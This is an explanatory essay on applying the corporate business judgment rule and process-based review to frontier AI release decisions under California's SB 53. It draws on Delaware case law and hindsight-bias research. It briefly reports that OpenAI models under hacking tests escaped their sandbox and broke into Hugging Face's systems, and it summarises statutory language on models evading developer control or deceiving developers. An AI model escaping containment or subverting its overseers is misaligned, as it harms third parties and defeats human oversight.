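# The business judgment rule and process-based review of AI safety decisions

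## Safety frameworks that developers write and must then follow

Under the business judgment rule in American corporate law, when shareholders sue over a decision that turned out badly, the court presumes that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they served the company. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the court mostly examines how the board decided, not whether the decision was a good one. Process-based review of AI safety decisions would apply similar restraint to a developer's decision to train, release or hold back an AI model that might do serious harm. The reviewer would look at who decided, on what information and for what reasons, and would be slow to substitute their own judgment for the developer's.

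Since January 1, 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use computing power as a proxy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is considered large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant here apply to large developers.

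A safety framework is a developer's own published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The developer typically names a dangerous ability (such as hacking without human guidance), a test result that would show a model has it, and the safeguards the developer will then put in place before going further. The major developers were publishing such documents before any law required them. The California legislature acknowledged this in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), but it also found that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

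### What SB 53 requires

The act requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, internal governance, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades the company's oversight. Another topic is the review of risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to release a model. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

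All this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the act defines in two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
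- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk must meet both parts of the statutory definition. An incident in which a model escapes its developer's control and does a few million dollars of damage would not qualify on those facts alone.

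Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), developers can be penalized for failing to follow their own framework, as well as for failing to publish one or to report an incident. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General may sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the final hearings, legislators gave up both provisions to meet opposition, and the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the resulting arrangement, in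 which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies then check their claims.

New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that are also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### The suspicion about self-written promises

If the state punishes a company for breaking safety promises it wrote itself, the company's lawyers have a reason to promise less, or to use wording that nobody can show was broken. Most of the argument over how to review safety decisions stems from the suspicion that companies will do this. For example, a developer might write, "We will add safeguards before release if the model solves more than 50% of the tasks in this test," which gives the Attorney General a number to check. It might instead write, "We will apply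 safeguards appropriate to the level of risk." That sentence creates very little legal risk for the company, since almost any safeguard that its staff thought appropriate at the time arguably satisfies it. The act requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, and on a natural reading both sentences do that.

It is unclear how strong the incentive to write vague promises is in practice. The maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company under the duty, which looks too small to make a company rewrite its framework. But penalties for multiple violations can add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it far more than the fine. Companies also have some reason to be precise, because a precise promise may win credit with customers, staff and legislators that a vague one would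 not.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This pattern is consistent with the suspicion, but ordinary competition between developers could also explain it, and the finding does not separate the two. Ziosi and her co-authors think California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be as it puts the act into practice.

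### The amendments proposed in 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI tools. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the state said this break-in did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

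Three of the four categories in the act's definition require actual harm: death, bodily injury, or the harm that makes a risk catastrophic. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads the act as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks narrower than that, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception.

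A developer's duty to follow its own framework has no such harm threshold. If a developer promised in its framework to contain models under test in a specific way and failed to do so, the Attorney General could in principle seek a penalty for a model's escape even if the escape was not a reportable incident. Whether the promise could be enforced would depend on its wording.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The amendments would require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls. OpenAI had not supported the act until after Newsom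 signed it, and some readers saw its new position as self-serving. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra cost would burden smaller developers most and could protect OpenAI from them, though he acknowledged that the safeguards might still be needed.

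The request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session and has not been granted as of December 2026. On November 17, Moses (2026) reviewed the state's new statutes on AI auditing in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found that none requires developers to undergo an audit, and concluded that for now there was "just SB 53".

A day later, Newsom released recommendations from a panel of experts that go well beyond OpenAI's proposal. The state would set baseline safety standards, independent auditors would test models against them, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would shorten to 48 hours. The recommendations are meant to guide legislation and are not binding. Legislators can propose new bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI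 Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January. But California bills ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would not bind developers until 2028 unless it won a two-thirds vote for urgency or took some other special route.

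State standards would only partly address the suspicion that developers write loose frameworks because they must then follow them. A developer could no longer promise less than the baseline, but it would still write any commitments above the baseline itself, and it would have the same reason to keep them loose.

### Four things a reviewer can examine

A judge, regulator or auditor reviewing a safety decision can look at the outcome, which is what happened after the developer acted, or at the substance, which is whether the decision was right or at least reasonable. They can also check adherence by comparing what the developer did with what its framework says, or examine the process, including who made the decision, on what information, for what reasons and under what conflicts of interest.

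SB 53 mainly requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. It sets no standard of safety that a model must meet before release, and outcomes matter chiefly in defining which incidents must be reported. It regulates process indirectly, by requiring a developer to describe its internal governance and how it reviews safeguards before a release, and then to follow what it described. The state can therefore hold a developer to a decision procedure, but only to the one the developer chose to write down.

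An invented example shows most clearly how the four differ. A developer has promised in its framework to add safeguards if a model solves more than 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. Its new model solves 46%, with a margin of error of 6 points. Two engineers object in writing to the release. A committee reads a ten-page summary and approves the release in one meeting, without the added safeguards. The example has two versions that are identical up to the release, after which serious harm follows in only one.

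In the first version, a reviewer of outcomes would establish how large the harm was and whether the model contributed to it or the attackers would have succeeded without it. In the second version, the reviewer would have nothing to examine, although the developer took the same risk.

A reviewer judging the substance of the decision would start with the score. A score of 46% with a margin of 6 points means a plausible range from 40% to 52%. If the margin is a conventional 95% interval, and nothing else is known about the model, there is roughly a one in ten chance that its true success rate is above the 50% line. Whether that chance is too high depends on what a malicious user could do with a model at that level, how burdensome the extra safeguards would have been, and how easily the developer could have found out more. A test of about 265 independent tasks gives a margin of 6 points, and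 four times as many tasks would halve it. The reviewer might also question the line itself, since a model at 49% is hardly safer than one at 51%. All this takes technical skill, and the reviewer must still decide how much risk is acceptable, because SB 53 does not specify it.

Checking whether the developer followed its framework is quicker. The model scored 46%, below the framework's 50% threshold, so the developer owed no extra safeguards. Neither the engineers' objections nor the harm changes that. The one gap in this argument is that "solves more than 50%" could refer to the measured score or to the model's underlying ability. If the developer had promised elsewhere in the framework to allow for measurement error, the upper end of the range would exceed the threshold and the release would be a breach. Even this dispute is possible only because the framework includes a number. If the developer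 had promised safeguards for models with "significant" hacking ability, the reviewer would have had very little to compare with its conduct.

A reviewer of process would ask for the papers rather than reassess the 46%. They would check whether the ten pages included the margin of error or only the score, whether the two objections were mentioned, and whether anyone answered them. They would also ask who sat on the committee, whether any member's bonus depended on the launch date, and whether anyone suggested a longer test. The answers are the same in both versions of the story because the committee did the same things in each.

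Process review can also fail to catch a bad decision. Suppose the committee had read the full results, heard both engineers and written down why it disagreed with them. It might still have approved the same model on the same score, and the same harm might have followed. A reviewer who could examine only the process would then have little basis for faulting the committee. American courts have long accepted this consequence when they review the decisions of company boards.

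## What the business judgment rule protects

Most of the American law on company boards comes from Delaware, the legal home of most large public companies. Shareholders who think a board has damaged their company can sue the directors there on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Specialist judges in the Court of Chancery hear these suits first, without a jury, and the losing side can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

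The standard statement of the business judgment rule's presumption comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). The board of Meyers Parking System had given a Mr Fink, who had allegedly picked the directors himself, a five-year employment contract with a bonus of 5% of pre-tax profits. The contract was to continue even if he could no longer do the job. A shareholder sued without first asking the board to act, arguing that asking would have been futile. The court held that he had not shown this. The issue was procedural, but to decide when asking is futile, the court had to settle when judges should leave a board's decision alone.

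Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis*, a teaching text, explains that the presumption rests on the Delaware statute that gives boards the power to manage companies. If judges replaced boards' bad decisions with better ones, they would be managing the companies themselves. Judges also know that a failed decision tends to look worse in hindsight than it did when the board made it.

### The elements of the rule

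The business judgment rule applies only if the board made a decision. The rule can protect directors who considered a risk and chose to do nothing about it, because that choice is a decision. If they never considered the risk, they made no decision, and judges assess the failure under the separate duty of oversight.

The directors must also be disinterested, meaning that they get no personal benefit from the decision that shareholders in general do not share. They must be independent of anyone who does get such a benefit. Courts expect evidence of such a conflict. In one case, Disney shareholders argued that the company's chief executive, Michael Eisner, had backed a lavish contract for a fellow executive so that his own pay would rise too. The courts found this illogical because Eisner held several million options on Disney stock, which his colleague's new options would dilute.

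Good faith means the directors were honestly trying to serve the company. They lack good faith if they act for some other purpose, intend to break the law, or knowingly ignore a duty to act.

Finally, the directors must have informed themselves of all reasonably available information that was material, or important, to the decision. They fail this requirement only if they were grossly negligent. A director who takes less care than a reasonable director would is negligent, but gross negligence is a much larger departure from that standard, close to recklessness. A board can therefore miss something that a careful board would have caught and still count as informed.

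The shareholders carry the burden of proof on all of this. The directors do not have to prove that they were careful or honest unless the shareholders first produce good evidence that they were not.

### How the Trans Union directors lost

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union because of how they had made a decision, though nobody questioned their honesty. Trans Union mainly leased railcars and had more tax credits than it could use. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was nearly 65 and close to mandatory retirement, began to consider selling the company to a buyer with enough taxable income to use the credits.

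On September 5, 1980, the chief financial officer, Donald Romans, showed senior managers rough figures on whether they could buy the company themselves with borrowed money. At $50 a share, the company's cash flow would easily cover the debt. At $60, it would cover the debt only with difficulty. He had not tried to estimate what the company was worth. Van Gorkom said he would take $55 for his own shares. He then asked the controller to check whether a buyer could finance that price, and on September 13 he proposed it to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. The stock was trading at about $38. Within days Pritzker was ready to make an offer, and he demanded an answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21.

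Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on the Saturday and told almost nobody what it was for. An hour beforehand, he described the offer to the senior managers, and nearly all of them opposed it. Romans thought the price was too low. At the board meeting, Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary of the terms, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. Van Gorkom had not read it either. He did not tell them that he had suggested the $55 price himself, or how he had arrived at it. After about two hours, the directors agreed to sell the company for roughly $690 million. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

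The Delaware Supreme Court paid close attention to the questions the directors did not ask. None of them asked Van Gorkom where the $55 came from. Romans had told the board that $55 was within the range of a fair price, but at the beginning of the range. No director asked him why it was at the bottom, whether they could see his study, or whether his department could assess the price in the 36 hours that remained. The court reasoned that if one had, Romans would have explained that his figures tested only whether a buyer could carry the debt, and that senior managers thought the offer inadequate.

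The court rejected three reasonable-sounding arguments from the directors. The first was that the price was about 45% above the market price. The court answered that the directors themselves believed the market undervalued Trans Union, so a premium over the market price was little evidence of the company's value. The directors also pointed to their experience. Of the five outside directors, four were chief executives and one had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. The court said this experience could not replace information they never had. Finally, the directors argued that other bidders later had months to offer more, but the court said the merger agreement had made it difficult for anyone to compete with Pritzker.

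The board had met again in October to loosen the agreement, and it repeated its mistake by approving the amendments before anyone had written them down. The text arrived two days later and made it harder to withdraw from the sale, but Van Gorkom signed it without checking it against what the board had authorised. The directors finally reviewed the whole history in January 1981, after shareholders had sued. The court found that by then they could not withdraw without risking a suit from Pritzker.

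The court held the directors grossly negligent and liable to the shareholders for the fair value of their stock, although the shareholders had never claimed that $55 was a grossly inadequate price. It said that a board must have some sound basis for the price it accepts, though not necessarily an outside valuation, and that judges must assess this on the information reasonably available when the board decided. The directors lost under this rule because they wanted credit for what they had learned and done in the following four months. The same rule also protects directors, since shareholders cannot use later bad news to show that a decision was uninformed when the board made it.

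Generalising from *Van Gorkom* is risky. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, it is the only case in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for a breach of the duty of care, and the same facts would probably not lead to liability today. Judges have kept the doctrine but now apply it more leniently.

### How the Disney directors won

Disney's directors paid no damages for a far more embarrassing decision. In 1995 the company hired Michael Ovitz, one of the most powerful agents in Hollywood, as its president, and fourteen months later it dismissed him without cause. His contract therefore entitled him to severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued in January 1997, and the suit reached the Delaware Supreme Court twice.

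In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether the shareholders had alleged enough for their suit to continue. Their best evidence came from Graef Crystal, a pay consultant who had advised the board. After Ovitz left, Crystal wrote that he wished he had made a spreadsheet showing what it would cost to fire Ovitz. The court called it a close case and said the boards' procedures, as the shareholders described them, had been casual if not "sloppy and perfunctory". But a Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they have chosen with reasonable care, and Crystal's later regret did not show that the board had been wrong to rely on him at the time. The court upheld the dismissal of the complaint and let the shareholders file a revised one.

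The new complaint led to a 37-day trial and then to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006). The court first described what good practice would have looked like. Every member of the board's compensation committee would have received a spreadsheet showing what Ovitz would receive in each foreseeable situation, including dismissal in each year of his contract. Someone who understood the spreadsheet would have explained it to them, and the committee would have attached it to the minutes.

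The real committee met for one hour, with other items on its agenda. It had a summary of the contract's terms but no draft of the contract. Crystal was available by telephone, but nobody called him.

The court nevertheless found that the members had known roughly what they were agreeing to. From the summary, they could calculate the cash Disney would owe if it dismissed Ovitz after a year. Four years of salary at $1 million, four bonuses at $7.5 million and a $10 million fee came to $44 million, or about $40 million after a discount for early payment. The remaining $92 million or so was the value of his stock options. The members knew what earlier executives' options had been worth, and a colleague, Raymond Watson, testified that he had taken them through his own spreadsheets at the meeting. Two members could not remember seeing the spreadsheets, but nine years had passed and the trial judge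 believed Watson. The members also knew that Ovitz would give up $150 million to $200 million in commissions by leaving his agency, and that he had asked for protection against that loss.

Disney's committee met for less time than the Trans Union board, so the length of the meeting cannot explain why one group won and the other lost. The difference was probably preparation. Nobody had valued Trans Union, but Watson, Crystal and the Disney committee's chairman had worked on the value of Ovitz's package in the weeks before the meeting, and the other members learned of their findings.

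### What is left of substantive review

The shareholders in *Brehm* also argued that, regardless of the procedure, the contract itself was careless because it gave Ovitz a reason to get himself dismissed early. They called this a breach of "substantive due care". The court replied that no such duty exists: "Due care in the decisionmaking context is process due care only." It added that judges do not weigh directors' decisions or even decide whether they are reasonable, because judges who did so would become "super-directors".

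A court can still intervene when a decision is irrational. Shareholders usually frame this as a claim of waste, meaning that the company received so little in an exchange that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment could have thought it adequate. If the company received something substantial and the directors honestly thought the deal worthwhile, there is no waste, even if a judge later concludes that the risk was unreasonable. One court reasoned that boards would otherwise turn down risks worth taking.

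The shareholders also argued that Disney could have dismissed Ovitz for cause and paid him nothing. The court accepted that they might be right, but a rational board could still prefer to pay him rather than spend a great deal of money and attention on a lawsuit that Disney might lose. The court also suggested that irrationality may matter mainly as evidence of bad faith. A decision that makes no sense as an attempt to help the company raises doubt about whether the directors were trying to help it.

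### Two standards, and whether directors follow the stricter one

The law sets a higher standard for how directors should act than courts use to decide whether they are liable. In 1993, the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg described this as the difference between standards of conduct and standards of review. Directors should inform themselves properly and take reasonable care, but a court will find them liable only for gross negligence. A driver, by contrast, should take reasonable care, and a court applies that same standard after an accident. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* makes the broader claim that, in every situation, the test a Delaware court applies is more forgiving than the conduct the law expects.

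One objection is that directors will learn the lenient test and follow that one, because their lawyers read the opinions and can tell a board how little it needs to do. The Delaware Supreme Court came close to inviting this when it said that the ideals of good corporate governance are highly desirable but "do not define standards of liability". It said that shareholders who dislike a sloppy board can vote the directors out or sell their shares.

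The objection has some force, but it overlooks the burden of being sued. Disney's directors won only after nine years of litigation, and the Delaware Supreme Court remarked that there would have been nothing to litigate if the committee had followed good practice. Directors who want to avoid a trial altogether therefore have to do much more than avoid gross negligence, and the court's hypothetical spreadsheet gave their lawyers an example to follow. Boards did change their habits after *Van Gorkom*, though they may have kept better records without making better decisions. The incentive also depends on somebody being able to sue. Where no one can, a lenient standard of review leaves directors with little reason to meet the standard of conduct beyond their own conscience and reputation.

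### When the presumption falls

The presumption of good judgment no longer applies if shareholders show that the directors were conflicted, acted in bad faith, used a grossly negligent process or made a decision with no rational business purpose. The directors must then usually prove that their actions were entirely fair to the company and its shareholders. Under this "entire fairness" standard, judges review the substance of the decision, examining both the price and the dealing, including who proposed the transaction and what they disclosed.

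Enhanced scrutiny lies between these extremes. Delaware courts developed it for situations that tempt even honest directors. Directors facing a hostile takeover, for example, may want to protect their own jobs. Under *Unocal* (1985), they must therefore show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company and that their response was proportionate to it. Under *Revlon* (1986), once a board has decided to sell control of the company, it must try to get the best value reasonably available for shareholders. In both situations a judge asks whether the directors acted reasonably, which the business judgment rule normally forbids.

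A board can sometimes regain the more lenient treatment by giving the decision to a committee of independent directors, or by making it conditional on a vote of shareholders who have no personal stake in the deal. In *Corwin* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to a merger because a majority of disinterested shareholders had approved it in a fully informed and uncoerced vote. Such a vote does not have this effect if the merger is already subject to entire fairness review. Holders of nearly 70% of Trans Union's shares voted for its sale, but the vote did not protect the directors because they had not told shareholders all the material facts.

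### Liability waivers and the laws of 2025

After *Van Gorkom*, the cost of directors' liability insurance rose sharply, and the Delaware legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law. This section allows a company's charter, the founding document that sets its basic rules, to exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. Such exemptions have become standard, but they do not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law.

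Disney had one of these clauses, so the directors' liability depended on whether they had acted in bad faith or only carelessly. The shareholders argued that making a major decision without adequate information was bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that if gross negligence counted as bad faith, the clauses would protect nobody. Bad faith requires something worse, such as an intention to harm the company or a "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". A court may therefore criticise a grossly careless but honest decision by the directors of a typical Delaware company, and may block a transaction that has not yet closed, but the directors will not owe damages.

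Legislators in two states gave directors further protection in 2025. Delaware's Senate Bill 21, signed in March, makes it easier for deals involving a conflicted director or a controlling shareholder to avoid entire fairness review, usually through approval by independent directors or disinterested shareholders. It also limits the company records that shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and papers given to the board. This matters for any review of process because an objection that never reached the board may now be much harder to find. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* in early 2026.

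Texas went further in May with Senate Bill 29, which writes the business judgment rule into statute for companies listed on a national exchange and for others that opt in. Shareholders of these companies must now prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, so gross negligence is no longer enough. The Trans Union directors would very likely have won under that test, since nobody accused them of fraud or bad faith. Thompson (2025), in a history of American corporate law, leaves open whether the recent statutes, court decisions and moves of companies between states will disrupt a longstanding pattern.

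### The invented release under the rule

In the invented example, the committee released a model that scored 46% against a 50% threshold, over two engineers' objections. Suppose the committee were the board of a Delaware company, and shareholders sued over the company's losses from the resulting harm.

The committee clearly made a decision. Whether its members were disinterested would depend on how the company paid them. A personal bonus for launching by a certain date could count as a conflict if it was large enough to matter to them. If most of the committee had such a bonus, the directors might have to prove that the release was entirely fair to the company. Owning stock in the developer would not normally count as a conflict, because every shareholder gains when the stock rises.

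The dispute would mostly be about what information the committee had. The margin of error and the objections were both available, and both seem material when the score is 4 points below the threshold. If the committee's ten-page summary included them, the shareholders would have almost no case. If the summary gave only the 46% score, someone should have asked how reliable it was, and the committee would look more like the Trans Union board, which heard that $55 was at the bottom of the range and never asked why.

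Even so, the committee would have a better defence than the Trans Union directors did. It had a written report from experts, and directors may rely on such reports in good faith. The shareholders could invoke an exception from *Brehm*, which applies when the missing information was so obviously important that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the experts said. A test score's missing margin of error might qualify, but a judge could easily disagree.

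The engineers' objections are less decisive than they seem. When Disney hired Ovitz, nobody told the full board that two senior executives had at first opposed it. The Delaware Supreme Court still found the directors fully informed. But those executives mainly objected to reporting to Ovitz, and Eisner had resolved that issue before the board voted. At Trans Union, the managers objected to the price, which was what the board had to judge. If the engineers had written that the test understated what the model could do, their objection would be much closer to the one at Trans Union.

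The shareholders would fail if they argued that a sensible company would have run a longer test or added the safeguards anyway. Releasing a model that scored below the company's own threshold is not irrational, and the harm that followed does not show what the committee knew beforehand.

A bad-faith claim would be stronger if the framework also required the developer to allow for measurement error, because the release would then have breached the framework and therefore SB 53. If the members understood this and released the model without the safeguards, they knowingly broke the law, and neither the presumption nor a liability waiver would protect them. A knowing breach would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. If the members never noticed the problem, the worst likely finding would be gross negligence, and a standard charter clause would spare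 them damages for that.

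## Hindsight bias and how far reviewing the process corrects it

A judge reviewing the hypothetical release under the business judgment rule would have to set the harm aside and ask only what the committee knew when it approved the model. Psychologists have been testing since the 1970s whether people can do this. Most of the evidence suggests that they do it badly and that warning them about hindsight bias barely helps.

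Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both affect a review. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the quality of the decision is the same. In the invented release, a reviewer shows hindsight bias if, having heard about the harm, she thinks the committee should have put the chance that the model was really above the 50% line at one in three instead of one in ten. Another reviewer shows outcome bias if he accepts the figure of one in ten and agrees that the risk would have been tolerable had nothing happened, but condemns the committee anyway. A risk estimate that the developer wrote down at the time may restrain the first reviewer, but it will not affect the second.

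### The experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias with several hundred students in Israel, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), a reprint of his 1975 article. The students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group wasn't told how the war ended and put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Another group read the same passage with a final sentence saying that the British had won, and put the chance at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several possible endings, most of them false. Every time, students who were told an ending rated it more likely than students who were told none, by an average of about 11 percentage points.

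To check whether the students had simply learned something about colonial wars, Fischhoff told another 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates were still about 9 points too high. In a third experiment, he asked 94 students to guess what other students had answered without knowing the ending. Those who knew the ending guessed too high by about the same amount. A reviewer of a safety decision faces much the same task, since they have to work out what somebody else could have seen.

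People also misremember their own predictions. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred. Members of a release committee could therefore be honest and still wrong about how risky a model had looked to them. A decision record, made at the time and showing the evidence, options, objections and reasons, is better evidence than their testimony.

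Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for outcome bias in five experiments published in 1988. In most of them, participants judged a doctor's decision about treating or testing a patient. Participants knew the same statistics as the doctor, so they did not have to guess the odds, but they still rated the same decision higher when it turned out well.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested hindsight bias in a legal setting. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched slides and listened to half an hour of testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or a loose boat could jam under the bridge in winter and flood the land upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. Under the usual formula for reasonable care, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.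 The city therefore needed an operator only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

Some participants played a planning committee before any flood had happened, and 6 of 25 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. The others played jurors after a flood and heard practically the same testimony, but 29 of 51 (57%) found the city liable for not hiring one.

The judge also warned about half of these jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which events might have gone differently. Of those who heard the warning, 56% found against the city, compared with 58% of those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the warning failed because jurors did not have to act on it. In earlier studies that reduced the bias, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened.

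Defendants still try to counter hindsight bias with warnings. *I'm not a doctor but I'm here to help* (2025) discusses a lawsuit over a missed stroke in which the hospital wanted its expert witness to caution against hindsight. The flood experiment gives little reason to expect such a warning to help much, although it tested a judge's instruction rather than an expert's testimony.

*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne 1999) tested adults eligible for jury service rather than students. The adults watched a videotaped summary of a lawsuit over environmental damage from a railroad accident, and they too showed a hindsight effect. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi used the same case to argue that juries set punitive damages poorly, largely because jurors cannot avoid hindsight bias. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, the legal scholar Richard Lempert argued that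 their work failed to make the case for reform.

Judges are also vulnerable to hindsight bias, as Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found in a 2001 study cited in *Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004). Hastie and Viscusi, however, found judges less susceptible than jurors. If they are right, this is a modest argument for Delaware's practice of trying these suits without a jury.

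Some recent experiments have failed to reproduce hindsight bias. In 2000, Rachlinski's *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* reported that every published test had reproduced it, in nearly 130 experiments. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records three recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated, with 890 participants, the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which means that the average person who knew the ending gave a higher estimate than roughly 73% of those who did not. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) found no such effect, and Seda's team concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly.

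A study may produce a null result only because it was too small, and two null results do not outweigh a literature in which Roese and Vohs (2012) found hindsight bias among auditors, managers and business founders. But these two results are a reason not to assume that hindsight distorts every review by a fixed amount.

### When a bad outcome is evidence

Harm is some evidence that a decision was careless, so a reviewer should not ignore it. Suppose developers make 1,000 release decisions and 20% of them are careless. Serious harm follows 6% of the careless decisions and 2% of the careful ones. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) Harm then follows 12 of the 200 careless decisions and 16 of the 800 careful ones. If a reviewer knows only that harm followed a decision, the chance that it was careless is 12 in 28, or about 43%. The reviewer is right to raise the estimate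 from 20% to 43%, and hindsight bias is any increase beyond that.

The excess could decide a case, because the plaintiff in an American civil suit normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. At a 43% probability of carelessness, harm alone does not meet that standard. A reviewer whose estimate rises to 60% because of hindsight would find against the developer, even though most of the decisions that led to harm were careful.

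In *Finding Error* (2003), Sanchirico complains that legal writers on hindsight bias have almost entirely overlooked this kind of legitimate inference. He argues that if a defendant was in a position to know about a danger and cannot or will not reveal everything it knew, the accident is evidence of what it knew.

He illustrates this with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, the other holds the reverse, and a coin toss decides which urn goes on the table. One group privately sees a ball drawn from it and put back. A second group, which did not see the ball, should put the chance that it was red at 50%. Both groups then watch another draw, and the ball is red. This raises the chance that the urn is the mostly red one to 75%, and a mostly red urn would probably have produced a red ball the first time too. The second group should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that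 the first group saw a red ball from 50% to 62.5%, which means a later event has properly changed its view of what other people knew earlier.

Some jurors in the flood experiment may have reasoned this way, since a city that had built and operated a bridge probably knew things about it that never came out in the testimony. Baron and Hershey's participants may likewise have supposed that the doctor had noticed something about the patient that the statistics left out. Sanchirico accepts that the bias exists but thinks such experiments may overstate it, in which case a remedy based on them would overcorrect. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* (2016) also defends using outcomes as evidence. She would have judges weigh how much a bad outcome reveals about the decision against how much it might mislead the jury.

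A frontier developer can clearly know about its own model, but how much of that knowledge a reviewer can see depends largely on the decision record. If the reviewer of the hypothetical release has the full test results, the ten-page summary and the engineers' objections, the harm adds little evidence about how careful the committee was. If the developer kept no minutes and lost the objections, the harm is one of the few pieces of evidence left, and the reviewer can fairly give it more weight.

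### The rule as an answer to hindsight

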